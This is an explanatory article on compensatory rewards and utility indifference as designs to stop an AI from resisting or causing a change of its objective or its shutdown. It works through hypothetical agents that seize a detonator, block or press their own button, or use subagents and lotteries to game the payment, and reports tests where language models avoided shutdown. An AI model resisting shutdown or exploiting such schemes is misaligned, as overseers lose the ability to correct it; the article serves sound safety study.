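# Compensatory rewards that make an agent indifferent between two objectives

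## Why would an agent resist or cause a change of its objective?

A compensatory reward is an amount that designers add to an agent's reward so that the agent expects the same total whether or not its objective changes. This is meant to remove any motive for interfering with the change. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. This precaution is weaker than it looks, because a capable AI would start by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed changing how the AI scores outcomes so that an explosion counted for exactly as much as no explosion, which would leave the AI nothing to gain from seizing the detonator.

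Later work extended the method from destroying an agent to giving it a new objective. The method became part of the study of *corrigible* agents, which cooperate with their makers' attempts to correct, alter or shut them down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion. Corrigibility requires several things besides not interfering with the off-switch, but the difficulty is easiest to see in that case.

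### Utility, reward and policy

A *utility function* assigns a number to each way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A *reward function* plays the same role in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical feedback. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines it as a function that assigns a number to each complete history, the full sequence of the agent's observations and actions. An agent seldom knows which outcome its actions will produce, so it calculates *expected utility* by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding the results. A *policy* is a rule that sets the agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every history it might meet. The agents discussed here follow the policy with the highest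 expected utility.

An agent that maximizes expected value will sometimes accept a smaller payoff for a higher chance of getting it. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates this with a casino game in which a coin toss pays $100 or $10, for an expected value of $55. A gambler who cares only about expected winnings should let the casino cut the larger prize to $90 if that raises the chance of winning it from one half to three quarters, because the expected value rises to $70. If both faces pay $100, the same gambler has no reason to pay to bias the coin. The discussion of buttons below is mostly an application of this arithmetic.

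### The present objective judges the future

The agent's first objective is u, and the objective it may move to is v. The *switch* is the change from u to v, and the *button* is whatever people use to trigger it. If the agent knows about the button and scores its options by u alone, it has a reason to keep people away from the button, because after a switch its actions would serve v and in most cases produce less u than if it had kept pursuing u. The agent would have this reason even without an instinct for survival. Soares and colleagues point out that it would still have this reason if it learned that its makers had intended v all along, because their intentions have no weight in u.

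*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with an agent that cares only about filling the world with titanium cubes. More cubes will exist if some agents care about cubes, and this agent is one of them. For the same reason, if it can rewrite its own code and finds the lines that carry out the switch, deleting them scores higher under u than leaving them in.

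The argument holds only under certain conditions. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised it for reinforcement learning in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They concluded that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of a modification and values the future by its current utility function. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that the reward function must not endorse being changed, and notes that some standard learning algorithms fail one or another of these conditions. Model-free agents, which learn the value of actions without using a model of the world to predict outcomes, do not evaluate future scenarios by their current utility function. Q-learning, a common method, does not predict how a modification would affect the agent's later policy. The incentive therefore applies to agents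 that plan. The same conditions that keep an agent from swapping its goal for an easier one also give it a reason to resist when its makers want to change that goal.

An agent's current objective can still give it a reason to adopt a new one. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers an agent whose utility function others can at least partly observe. If they would treat the agent better for changing that function, the change may serve its current objective.

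### An objective that includes the switch

The obvious repair is to write the switch into the objective: score the agent on u if no switch happens and on v if one does. Such an agent no longer has a reason to delete the switching code, because it already favours pursuing v in the worlds where somebody presses the button. But it now has two sources of score to compare. Write E(u) for the agent's expected achievement of u if it goes on pursuing u, E(v) for its expected achievement of v if it goes on pursuing v, and p for the probability of a press. The plan is then worth

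(1 − p) · E(u) + p · E(v).

Raising p by a small amount changes the total by that amount times E(v) − E(u). The agent therefore gains by lowering p when E(u) is larger and by raising p when E(v) is larger. If the two are equal, changing p doesn't affect the total, so the agent has no motive to change it.

In an invented example used throughout, an agent must choose one of three plans. Plan A is excellent for u but leaves the agent badly placed to pursue v, plan C does the reverse, and plan B is good for both. People will press the button with probability 0.1 unless the agent interferes, and the agent receives no compensatory reward.

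| Plan | E(u) | E(v) | Agent leaves the button alone | Agent blocks the button | Agent presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 9.2 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 8.9 | 9 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 12 | 3.9 | 3 | 12 |

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event *unriggable* if the agent's policy cannot change its expected probability. The press is unriggable as long as no plan can change its probability of 0.1, and the agent then picks A, for 9.2. If it can block the button, the value of A rises to 10, so it would give up anything up to 0.8 to do so. If it can press the button itself, it does best by choosing C and then pressing, for 12, the highest figure in the table. It would then be dropping a plan that would have achieved 10 of u for one that would have achieved 3.

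Shutdown is the special case in which v rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues give the agent a fixed payoff c for shutting down after a press and ask what happens as c varies. Suppose that blocking costs the agent k units of u and lowers the probability of a press by d. It pays to block whenever

d · (E(u) − k − c) > (1 − p) · k.

The left side of the inequality is the gain from ending up more often in the world without a press, and the right side is the loss k in cases where nobody would have pressed the button anyway. However large k is and however small d is, a low enough c satisfies the inequality. A symmetric theorem shows that a high enough c makes the agent accept a loss to cause the press. This second failure may be more dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that people press it.

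*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends a design that accepts this second incentive by giving the AI the goal of being shut down. If the AI has access to its off-button, it will simply press it. The paper argues that the remaining incentive to manipulate people into pressing the button is not such a serious problem.

The mechanism is not specific to shutdown. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at the door of a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. It earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without one. It also loses 1 if it asks for identification, or if a human check, which happens one time in a hundred, finds that it misassigned a wristband. The robot gives wristbands to the customers who look old enough if it is rewarded only for the door work. When it is rewarded for both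 jobs, it gives them to everybody, because a wristband on a teenager risks a rare penalty and almost guarantees a sale.

Agents that learn their values have the same incentive. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives a deliberately absurd example of an agent that is evenly split on whether it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may ask for guidance first. Its current values give each cake or death half a point. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths and scores 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake one cake (0.5) or cause three deaths (1.5), which averages 1, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong then has the agent score each future by the values it will hold in that future. Each cake or death counts for a full point if the answer endorses it, so asking averages 2 and the agent asks. But if it has worked out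 that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so it again avoids the question. If it expected the same answer but could bake three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3, and it would scheme to hear the answer. Changing how the agent scores its future therefore removes one reason to resist, but it also reveals a motive to avoid or seek an answer depending on how easy the resulting values are to satisfy.

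### How far the argument reaches

An agent can have these incentives without strictly maximising expected utility. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, where the choice affects only the probability of a press. If its preferences meet some coherence conditions, the agent reliably tries to prevent the press when it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and reliably tries to cause it when it prefers the opposite. The result depends heavily on the condition that the agent is indifferent to tampering with the button in itself and cares only about the consequences.

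Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions that condition, arguing that a general preference can reverse on request. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but would rather drop it once told to. Similarly, an agent that gives weight to people's wishes might take a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on is dangerous, and might prefer complying to defying the request. The objection has force against Thorstad's target, which is the use of shutdown arguments to support claims of existential risk. But an agent whose objective gives such requests no weight still has the incentive to resist. Soares and colleagues also doubt that this kind of deference covers the cases where people most need it. Their example is an agent told to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, whose programmers assume they can always voice dissatisfaction. The agent would gladly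 learn whether people respond better to opiates or to stimulants, but would resist if people tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging them.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Thorstad describes a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all since superseded, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the behaviour. Confusion about instructions explains such results at least as well as a model defending its objective. The results are also a poor test of the theory, because these systems have no utility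 function that a programmer can edit. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* acknowledges this, and compares the theoretical model with u and v to a textbook exercise about a perfect sphere rolling down a frictionless slope.

### Why equalising the scores once is not enough

If the problem is that E(u) and E(v) differ, designers might simply make them equal. It seems they could do this by adjusting v, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change how it ranks gambles. The adjusted v would therefore recommend the same actions after a switch.

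A fixed payoff for shutting down can make the agent indifferent to the button, but only until E(u) changes. If every plan in the example earns 10 for shutting down after a press, plan A is worth 10 with or without a press, and the agent has no reason to touch the button. If a setback then halves E(u) to 5, shutting down still earns 10, so the agent has a reason to cause a press. If good luck instead raises E(u) to 15, the agent has an equally strong reason to block the press. Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery.

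New information alone can make an indifferent agent prefer one objective to the other. In the *Pedagogical Guide*, a blue box holds $100 if a hidden coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails, and a red box holds $50. The player gets the blue box by default and the red one if anybody presses a button. Before the player sees the coin, both boxes have an expected value of $50. After seeing it, the player wants to press the button if the coin landed tails and to stop anyone from pressing it if the coin landed heads, although the contents of the boxes have not changed.

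The designers may fail to balance the two objectives even at the start. They would have to know the best the agent can achieve under each objective, and Arbital's *Utility indifference* notes that they cannot foresee the agent's best policies. When v depends on the agent's earlier choices, a single adjustment can fail even with perfect foresight. In the table, u ranks the plans A, B, C and v ranks them C, B, A, so multiplying v by a positive factor and adding a constant cannot make the rankings match. Adding 8 to v makes plan A worth 10 with or without a press, but it also makes plan C worth 20 with a press. A correction that works has to vary with the plan and change with the agent's expectations, so the proposals use a compensatory reward calculated at the time of the switch.

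Armstrong's 2015 paper sets out what a compensatory reward should achieve. The agent should act purely for u before the switch and purely for v after it, and should have no incentive to raise or lower the probability of the switch, a property called *indifference*. Acting purely for u before the switch is a separate requirement, which an agent can fail even if it never touches the button. If the probability of people pressing the button were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the agent in the example, which gets no compensatory reward, would move from A, now worth 8.4, to B, worth 8.8, to hedge against a switch it had not influenced. An agent acting purely for u would choose A at either probability.

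## How does a compensating payment make the agent indifferent?

An agent that counts u without a switch and v with one cares about the button only because E(u) and E(v) differ. A payment at the moment of the switch can close the gap. After a switch the agent expects E(v) from pursuing v, plus the payment. The switch leaves its total unchanged if that sum equals what it would have expected from going on with u:

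E(v) + payment = E(u), and so payment = E(u) − E(v).

If the agent expects more from u than from v, the payment is a bonus. If it expects more from v, the payment is negative, in effect a fine. This arrangement is *one-way compensation* because the agent receives the payment only if it switches, and the payment adjusts the value of switching to match the value of not switching, which stays the same. The shared value, here E(u), is the *reference level*.

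With the payment included, a plan is worth

(1 − p) · E(u) + p · [E(v) + E(u) − E(v)] = (1 − p) · E(u) + p · E(u) = E(u).

The two E(v) terms cancel, and p then drops out as well. The plan is worth E(u) whatever p is, even if the agent could change p by locking the door to the control room. The agent therefore compares plans by E(u) alone, exactly as it would if no button existed. After the switch the payment is fixed, so the agent pursues v alone.

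The three plans from the earlier example look like this once the payment is in place:

| Plan | E(u) | E(v) | Payment on a switch | Agent leaves the button alone | Agent blocks the button | Agent presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | +8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 8 | +1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 12 | −9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The agent chooses A. Blocking the button now adds nothing to the value of that plan, so if blocking reduces u by even a tenth of a unit, the agent does better not to block it. The value of plan C followed by a press has fallen from 12 to 3. The agent also stops hedging, because p no longer enters the calculation.

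The designers don't need a common scale for the two objectives either. If they doubled every number in v, plan A would have an E(v) of 4 and a payment of 6, and the total would still be 10.

Unlike a fixed payoff for shutting down, the payment keeps up with the agent's changing prospects, because its size depends on the history at which the switch happens. Take plan A again, with an equal chance of the setback that cuts E(u) to 5 and the good luck that raises it to 15, while E(v) stays at 2. The payment is then 3 after the setback and 13 after the luck, so the agent expects 5 in the first case and 15 in the second, with or without a press. Beforehand it expects the average, which is 10. This remains true if people are far more likely to press after a setback than after good luck. In general, let q(h) be the probability of reaching history h, and p(h) the probability of a press there. The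 plan is worth the sum over all h of

q(h) · [(1 − p(h)) · E(u|h) + p(h) · E(u|h)] = q(h) · E(u|h),

and the chances of a press disappear one history at a time. The agent can still influence q(h), as it must if it is to pursue u at all. The derivation does take for granted a figure for E(u) at a moment when the agent has stopped pursuing u, and how to obtain that figure is a difficulty of its own.

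### The first version: one objective and a chance event

Armstrong's 2010 report used a single utility function, u, with no second objective. It considered one chance event, X, which equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. In the detonator example, X = 1 means that the explosives go off. Arbital credits the report with the first technical proposal for any part of corrigibility, though not with a working solution.

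The construction starts from the set of all possible worlds, each of them a complete course of events. Armstrong sorts the worlds in which X takes place into groups, and two worlds belong to the same group if they have the same history up to X. Each group G then divides into the worlds where X comes out as 1, called G1, and the worlds where it comes out as 0, called G0. Write U(G1) and U(G0) for the average utility of the two halves, weighted by probability. The agent's new utility function is the same as u in every world where X comes out as 0 or never takes place. In a world of G1 it is

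u − U(G1) + U(G0).

The average of u over G1 is U(G1), which the second term cancels, so the new utility averages U(G0) there. Both halves of the group now have the same average, and shifting probability from one to the other leaves the group's value unchanged. Anything the agent learns before X is part of the history that all the worlds in a group share, so new information can rule out a whole group but not part of one. The result therefore holds at every moment before X, and the agent's decisions before X are the same whatever p is.

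The grouping is necessary because applying one correction to all the worlds with an explosion fails. *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, an online post and discussion of an earlier version of the idea, shows why with an example in which an AI may or may not have a backup copy. The AI assigns utility 2 to every world except the one where it is blown up without a backup, which gets 0. If the four worlds are equally likely, the worlds with an explosion average 1 and those without average 2, so a single correction adds 1 to both explosion worlds.

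| World | Original utility | Single correction | Correction by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, no explosion | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Backup, explosion | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| No backup, no explosion | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No backup, explosion | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The single correction makes both averages 2, so the AI is indifferent as long as it doesn't know whether it has a backup. Once it learns that it has none, it values an explosion at 1 and no explosion at 2, so it wants to prevent the explosion. Correcting each group separately adds nothing in the worlds with a backup and adds 2 to the value of an explosion in the worlds without one. The AI then stays indifferent even after it learns whether it has a backup.

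Armstrong also proved that if the balance holds for each group, it holds for any collection of groups. An AI that cannot yet tell two groups apart can therefore correct them together and refine the correction later without invalidating its earlier calculations. People can also run a check with a cruder version of the AI's utility function that they understand. They can sort worlds as finely as they are able and confirm that the averages for the two results of X agree.

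### Why a quantum event?

Armstrong preferred X to be a quantum measurement because its probability, p, stays constant as the AI learns more. An ordinary coin toss is uncertain mostly because nobody has measured the coin well enough, so a sufficiently capable AI might work out how it will land, and p would change as the AI learned more. The proof about collections of groups also requires a constant p, since combining the groups preserves the balance only if X has the same probability in each.

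The more awkward problem is a division by zero. To find the average utility of the worlds where X comes out as 0, the AI adds up their utilities, each multiplied by its probability, and divides the total by the probability of that result. If the AI has become certain that X will come out as 1, both the total and the probability are zero, so the average is undefined, and so is the correction for the remaining worlds. What happens next depends on how the program handles undefined values, which is risky in a device meant to control a dangerous AI. If a quantum measurement sets X, both results stay possible until the measurement happens. Armstrong's second choice was a coin toss in a chaotic environment.

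Both results must stay possible, but the designers can make a detonation almost certain whenever someone presses the button, with only a tiny chance that the measurement blocks it. The AI still plans as if the measurement would always block the detonation, because the new utility function values each group at the average of its worlds without an explosion. Armstrong notes in his 2015 paper that the direction of the correction matters. If the designers instead corrected the worlds without an explosion to match those with one, the AI would behave as if the explosives always worked.

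One participant in the online discussion suggested setting the explosion's probability to zero in the AI's beliefs, since the AI is meant to act as if the explosion were impossible. Armstrong agreed that the effect would be the same but thought the method unwise. The AI might deduce that people had tampered with its beliefs and, because it would still prefer survival, try to repair them. It might also see an event to which it had assigned zero probability. Changing the AI's values instead leaves its beliefs accurate.

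The same participant doubted that the detonator example would work as Armstrong hoped. An AI that ignores the explosives must still consider that the person watching it might telephone the power plant or use another switch. It would therefore keep appearing cooperative until it could survive every countermeasure it did care about. Armstrong conceded that the explosives might make little difference to the final outcome, but suggested that they might at least gain some time while the AI dealt with the other precautions first. The whole method is limited in this way, because the payment, or in this version the correction, removes the motive to interfere with one specified event, and the designers have to specify the right one.

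### An attempt to cheat with a lottery ticket

Another participant thought the scheme was broken, and the exchange that followed explains why the groups depend on history. Suppose an agent can buy a lottery ticket that gains it 99 with probability 0.01 and loses it 1 otherwise, so the expected gain is zero. The agent instructs a helper to try to destroy the agent if the ticket loses, then stops looking at the world until after midnight. In nearly all the worlds where nobody attacks the agent, it has won. If indifference means that being destroyed counts for as much as surviving, and surviving now usually means having won, then the losing worlds seem to count as wins and the ticket seems to be worth 99 for certain.

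Armstrong replied that the correction applies to the result of X and to nothing else. All that the helper can do is set off the detonator, and the quantum measurement inside it then lets the signal through or blocks it. By that time the draw is over. A world in which the ticket lost and the explosion happened shares its history with a world in which the ticket lost and the explosion failed, and Armstrong's rule matches those two. Both are worth −1. The winning worlds are worth 99 whatever X does, so buying the ticket is still worth

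0.99 · (−1) + 0.01 · 99 = 0.

The objector accepted this and traced part of the confusion to a definition that grouped worlds by what the AI could observe before X. An agent that has shut its eyes cannot observe the draw, so this definition would have grouped winning and losing worlds together and allowed the trick to work. Armstrong added that the scheme could still be broken by an agent able to influence the probabilities of quantum events, or by somebody who offered the agent a reward for giving up its indifference.

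### From an explosion to a new objective

The 2015 paper applied the same correction to a change of objective. When the agent receives a signal to switch from u to v, its utility becomes v, minus the value of v it expects if the change goes through, plus the value of u it would expect if the change failed. The agent also keeps any payments from earlier changes. The first adjustment cancels what the agent expects to gain or lose from the new objective, and the second compensates it for losing the old one. Together they make up the payment E(u) − E(v).

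Armstrong separately proved a few consequences of this. If the agent can decide, at no cost to u, whether it will later pursue v or some third objective w, it doesn't care which. It also has no incentive to make v easier to satisfy in advance. If it could raise E(v) under plan A from 2 to 7 without affecting u, the payment would fall from 8 to 3, and the agent would gain nothing.

More oddly, the payment can lead the agent to wait for a gain it will never collect. Suppose the agent can gain 3 units of u now or 5 later, and knows that it will be switched to v in between. It waits, because although it will stop pursuing u after the switch, the payment credits it with the 5 units it would have gained by continuing. Armstrong regards this as the intended behaviour, since an agent that acts purely for u should not act differently because a switch is approaching. But its builders get no units of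 u from the opportunity, whereas an agent that planned around the switch would have given them 3.

The payments also work in a chain. If the agent moves from u to v and later from v to w, the first payment brings the expected value of pursuing v up or down to that of u, and the second does the same for w relative to v. The total therefore remains what the agent expected from u at the start. Armstrong requires that the objectives be bounded, or at least that the agent be unable to achieve an unlimited amount of them. Otherwise both expectations might be infinite, and their difference would not give a definite payment.

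### A payment for changes of policy

People sometimes want to change what an agent does without changing what it is rewarded for. They may, for instance, take over a robot's controls for an hour and then hand them back. Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, noticed that one formula covers this case along with the change of objective. Let the agent have objective u and follow policy π₀, and let people want to move it to objective v and policy π₁. The payment is

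V(u | π₀) − V(v | π₁),

where V is the agent's own estimate of the reward that it will get under the policy in question. If each policy is the best one for its objective, the formula reduces to E(u) − E(v). If only the policy changes, u appears in both terms. Suppose, to invent a case, that a robot expects to earn 10 in the next hour when it acts for itself and 6 when people steer it. A payment of 4 removes its reason to hide the remote control. For some learning methods, called off-policy, the agent's estimates don't depend on the policy it is actually following, and with the objective unchanged the payment is then zero.

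According to *All the indifference designs*, a survey of the proposals, the distinction between the two kinds of change is optional. One can describe every case as a change of policy if the policy includes the choice of which reward function the agent collects from.

V must be the agent's own estimate because the agent's incentives depend on what it expects to happen. Under plan A the agent will achieve 2 of v after a switch, but suppose it mistakenly expects 5. A payment of 8, calculated from the true figure, would make the switch look worth 13 to the agent, compared with 10 for continuing with u, so the agent would try to cause the switch. A payment of 5, calculated from the mistaken figure, would make both options look worth 10. The method therefore depends on the agent not distorting its estimates.

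### Seamless transition

In the cases so far, the switch might or might not happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider an agent that knows its objective will change from u to v at a fixed time t. This agent has a strong incentive to spend the time before t preparing for v. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead want a *seamless transition*, in which the agent pursues u until t, including by making long-term plans, and then pursues v, as if the change had come without warning.

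The payment is called a *corrective reward*. In the general definition, the agent follows policy π₀ until t and policy π₁ after it. Its official reward function is v from the beginning. Just after t, it also receives its estimate of the u it would have gone on to earn under π₀, minus its estimate of the v it will earn under π₁. The agent therefore pursues u before t only because it expects this corrective reward.

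A second definition covers agents that plan perfectly. Write V*(u) for the highest expected total of u that any policy could reach from the history just after t, and V(v) for the total of v that the agent's actual policy will reach from there. The corrective reward is

V*(u) − V(v).

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent maximising the expected sum of v and this payment acts optimally for u up to and including t, and optimally for v from then on. The second half of the claim is immediate, because after t the payment is already settled and only v remains to be maximised. For the first half, take any moment before the payment and write out what the agent expects in total:

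expected v + expected V*(u) − expected V(v).

The agent's current expectation of v is the average of what it will expect just after t, over all the histories it might have reached by then. The first and last terms therefore cancel, leaving the expected value of V*(u). This is the amount of u that the agent would achieve if it followed its current policy until the payment and the best policy for u afterwards. To maximize it, the agent must behave before t exactly as an optimal u-maximizer would.

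The theorem assumes that the agent knows the true model of its environment, meaning the probability of every observation given its actions, and that it runs for a limited number of steps. If the agent's model is wrong, Armstrong and O'Rourke say, the designers have to calculate the payment using that model rather than the true one, for the reason illustrated by the mistaken estimate of 5. The agent must also plan optimally, and so must whoever calculates the payment, because V*(u) is the value of the best possible plan for u. They have to find that plan for each history the agent might have at t, even though the agent will never carry it out. Even when all of these conditions hold, the agent has no motive to keep the payment in its code, since it would lose nothing in expectation by deleting it.

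### The wristband robot, with numbers

The robot at the concert shows the payment at work on a small scale. Armstrong and O'Rourke let each attendee be old enough to drink with probability 1/2, and let the robot's impression from looking at them be correct with probability 2/3. Honest work at the door means giving a wristband to those who look old enough and to nobody else. The robot is then wrong about one attendee in three. People check one attendee in a hundred, so it expects a penalty of 1/300 per attendee. Half of the attendees end up with wristbands, and each of these brings the robot 1 at the bar. For both jobs together it expects

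−1/300 + 1/2 = 149/300,

or slightly less than 0.5. If it gives everybody a wristband, it is wrong about every second attendee, and a check catches it with probability 1/200. In that case it pays the penalty of 1, loses the wristband and sells no drink. Otherwise it earns 1 at the bar:

1/200 · (−1) + 199/200 · 1 = 99/100.

Dishonesty almost doubles its reward.

Now let u be the door work and v the bar work. The robot receives the corrective reward when it moves from the door to the bar. An attendee with a wristband is worth 1 at the bar, so the corrective reward subtracts 1 for each of them, which the robot regains by serving the drink. Attendees without wristbands are worth nothing at the bar, so nothing is subtracted for them. The penalties from the door stay in the total because reward functions in this framework score the complete history, and V*(u) includes what has already happened.

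| Policy at the door | Door reward | Bar reward | Total without the payment | Total with the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wristbands for those who look old enough | −1/300 | 1/2 | 149/300 | −1/300 |
| Wristbands for everybody | −1/200 | 199/200 | 99/100 | −1/200 |
| Asking everybody for identification | −1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |

The honest policy now ranks highest. The robot still serves everyone who comes to the bar with a wristband, because by then it has already received the payment and gets a reward of 1 for each customer it serves. About a third of these customers are under age. The payment makes the robot do the door work only as well as the door reward requires, and that reward penalizes asking for identification so heavily that guessing ages is the better policy.

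The margin by which honesty beats giving wristbands to everybody has shrunk to 1/600 of a unit per attendee. A perfect planner still chooses honesty, because it takes the better option however small the difference, but small errors in the calculation can reverse the choice. Suppose the payment cancels only 99% of what the robot expects from the bar. The remaining 1% is worth 0.005 per attendee to the honest robot and 0.00995 to the dishonest one. That advantage of 0.00495 is about three times the margin, so the robot goes back to giving wristbands to everybody. With these numbers, the payment has to cancel more than about 99.7% of the bar reward for honesty to be the better option.

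## Which unrealised outcome should the payment be measured against?

After a switch, the payment credits the agent with E(u), the amount of u it would have achieved by carrying on. Nobody can observe that amount, so the designers have to define it by choosing a hypothetical course of events in which the agent keeps u. People might have decided not to press the button, they might have pressed it and found that it did nothing, or the agent might have taken a route on which they never got the chance to press it. The agent usually expects a different amount of u in each case, and because the payment is part of its score, it will exploit any difference that its actions can influence.

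### Conditioning on "no switch"

The simplest choice is the average of u over the cases in which nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues built this into a model with three steps. The agent takes an action a, then observes something, including whether anybody has pressed the button, and then takes a second action. Its utility is u if nobody has pressed. If somebody has, its utility is v plus the payment

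f(a) = E(u | no press; a) − E(v | press; a).

The vertical bar means "given that", so the first term is the average of u after action a in the cases without a press. The payment f(a) depends only on the first action, so after a press the agent picks the second action that is best for v, and the designers can calculate f(a) from that. The definition is therefore not circular, even though both averages depend on the second action, which the agent chooses knowing about the payment.

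As before, E(v) and the probability of a press cancel out, and the action is worth

E(u | no press; a).

Soares and colleagues prove that the agent therefore chooses the same first action as a u-maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button.

That certainty causes trouble when a button press is correlated with something the agent cares about. In the paper's example, a coin toss is worth 10 units of u if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can just watch, which has an expected value of 5, or it can build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E(u | no press) is 10 and the agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, and the payment then credits the agent with 10 units it could not have got, because leaving the button unpressed would not have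 changed how the coin landed.

Soares and colleagues call this *managing the news*, a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis's discussion of evidential decision theory. That theory ranks an action by what one should expect on learning that one has taken it, so it can favour an action that signals good fortune without causing it. The agent with the arm makes the same mistake when it treats a commitment to press the button after bad news as a way of preventing the bad news.

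The good outcome can be arbitrarily unlikely. If the agent buys the lottery ticket from the earlier example and a device presses the button whenever the ticket loses, E(u | no press) is 99. This trick failed against Armstrong's 2010 scheme, but it works against the 2015 formula because that formula averages over every history that ends without a press. *Forum digest* (2015), a summary of early online work on corrigibility, notes that the formula does not exactly reflect Armstrong's approach and that his version avoids this problem.

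The agent has the opposite incentive when good news triggers a button press. Suppose somebody has installed an arm that presses the button on heads. Then E(u | no press) is 0, and the agent can raise it to 5 by removing the arm. If people would shut the agent down after an event with very high utility under u, the agent has the same reason to change those people.

### A separate payment for each history

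A payment that varies with the history solves the coin problem, provided that the agent sees how the coin landed before receiving the payment. The agent is then credited with 0 after tails, so the plan with the arm is worth 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 0 = 5. This is no more than watching is worth, and the utility lost in building the arm makes the plan worse. Soares and colleagues mention corrections that vary in this way but leave them out of their simple model.

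Two examples in the comments on *Double indifference is better indifference*, an online post about agents that tamper with their own estimates, test whether this is enough. The first agent makes paperclips under u and staples under v. It receives between 1 and 10 units of resources, each number being equally likely, then decides whether to press the button, and then makes as many objects as it has units. It gets no payment. Instead it gives each objective a fixed weight of one half:

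½ · E(u | no press) + ½ · E(v | press).

Because the weights are fixed, the agent doesn't care how probable a press is. If presses are independent of the resources, both averages are 5.5 and so is the total. The agent does better by pressing only when it holds 10 units. E(v | press) is then 10, E(u | no press) is the average of 1 to 9, which is 5, and the total is 7.5. The agent still makes 5.5 objects on average, but the luckiest case gets half the weight even though it happens only one time in ten. Pressing in every case except 10 would also score 7.5. The 2015 formula in effect puts all the weight on u, so an agent using it here would press unless it held 10 units, and would score 10.

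Arbital calls such a button an "outcome pump" and gives a more dangerous example, in which an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. An agent that fixes the weight of a press at 25% commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid strikes. It then plans as if the chance of a strike had fallen to 25%.

Armstrong replied that compensatory payments don't have this flaw, because the payment depends on the resources the agent holds. An agent with n units expects n paperclips without a switch and n staples with one. The payment is therefore zero, and the total is n either way. This is true for every n, so the agent gains nothing by choosing when to press.

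The second example gets around this reply by keeping the agent ignorant. The agent builds a subagent and then goes to sleep for the rest of the game. The subagent receives between 1 and 10 units, which are useful only for making paperclips, and it can press the button that switches the sleeping agent from u to v. It can then make as many paperclips as it has units, or 42 staples. If it never presses and makes paperclips, the expected total is 5.5. Now suppose the agent has built it to press when it receives 1 to 5 units and then make staples. Nobody presses in the cases from 6 to 10, so E(u | no switch) is 8. E(v | switch) is 42, the payment is 8 − 42 = −34, and the plan is worth

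½ · 8 + ½ · (42 + 8 − 42) = 8.

The agent prefers this to 5.5, even though it gets paperclips only when the number is in the upper half of the range. It would do even better with a subagent that pressed whenever the number was below 10, since E(u | no switch) would then be 10. The payment can't depend on the number of units because the sleeping agent never learns it. Separate payments for each history therefore protect only against news the agent has received, and an agent that wants to manage the news can arrange not to receive it.

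### A button that occasionally fails

Armstrong answered the second example by making the phrase "no switch" more exact. Pressing the button starts a process that almost always changes the agent's objective but has a small chance of failing. The payment then compares two things that can happen after a press:

payment = E(u | press, failure) − E(v | press, success).

When the subagent presses, it holds between 1 and 5 units. If the process failed, the agent would expect the average of those numbers, 3. The payment is now 3 − 42 = −39, and a successful switch is worth 42 − 39 = 3. The plan is worth ½ · 8 + ½ · 3 = 5.5.

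| Subagent's rule and definition of "no switch" | Value counted for 1 to 5 units | Value counted for 6 to 10 units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never presses | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Presses for 1 to 5 units; "no switch" means any case without a switch | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Presses for 1 to 5 units; "no switch" means a press that failed | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |

As with the detonator, the chance of failure can be tiny. One commenter imagined a coin that comes up heads one time in a billion. After a button press, the agent's objective stays the same only if the coin lands heads. The agent still plans as if it will land heads.

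A short derivation shows why. The agent's total is

P(no press) · E(u | no press) + P(press) · E(u | press, failure).

The coin has no effect unless somebody presses, so the first average is the same for heads and tails, and we can also condition it on heads. The two terms then combine into E(u | failure), the amount of u expected if the process is going to fail. Conditioning on the failure is safe because the agent cannot change its probability, so the failure is not evidence about lottery tickets or resources. If the agent could influence the coin, the trick would work again, because the agent could have the button pressed in every case and arrange for the process to fail only when its lottery ticket wins.

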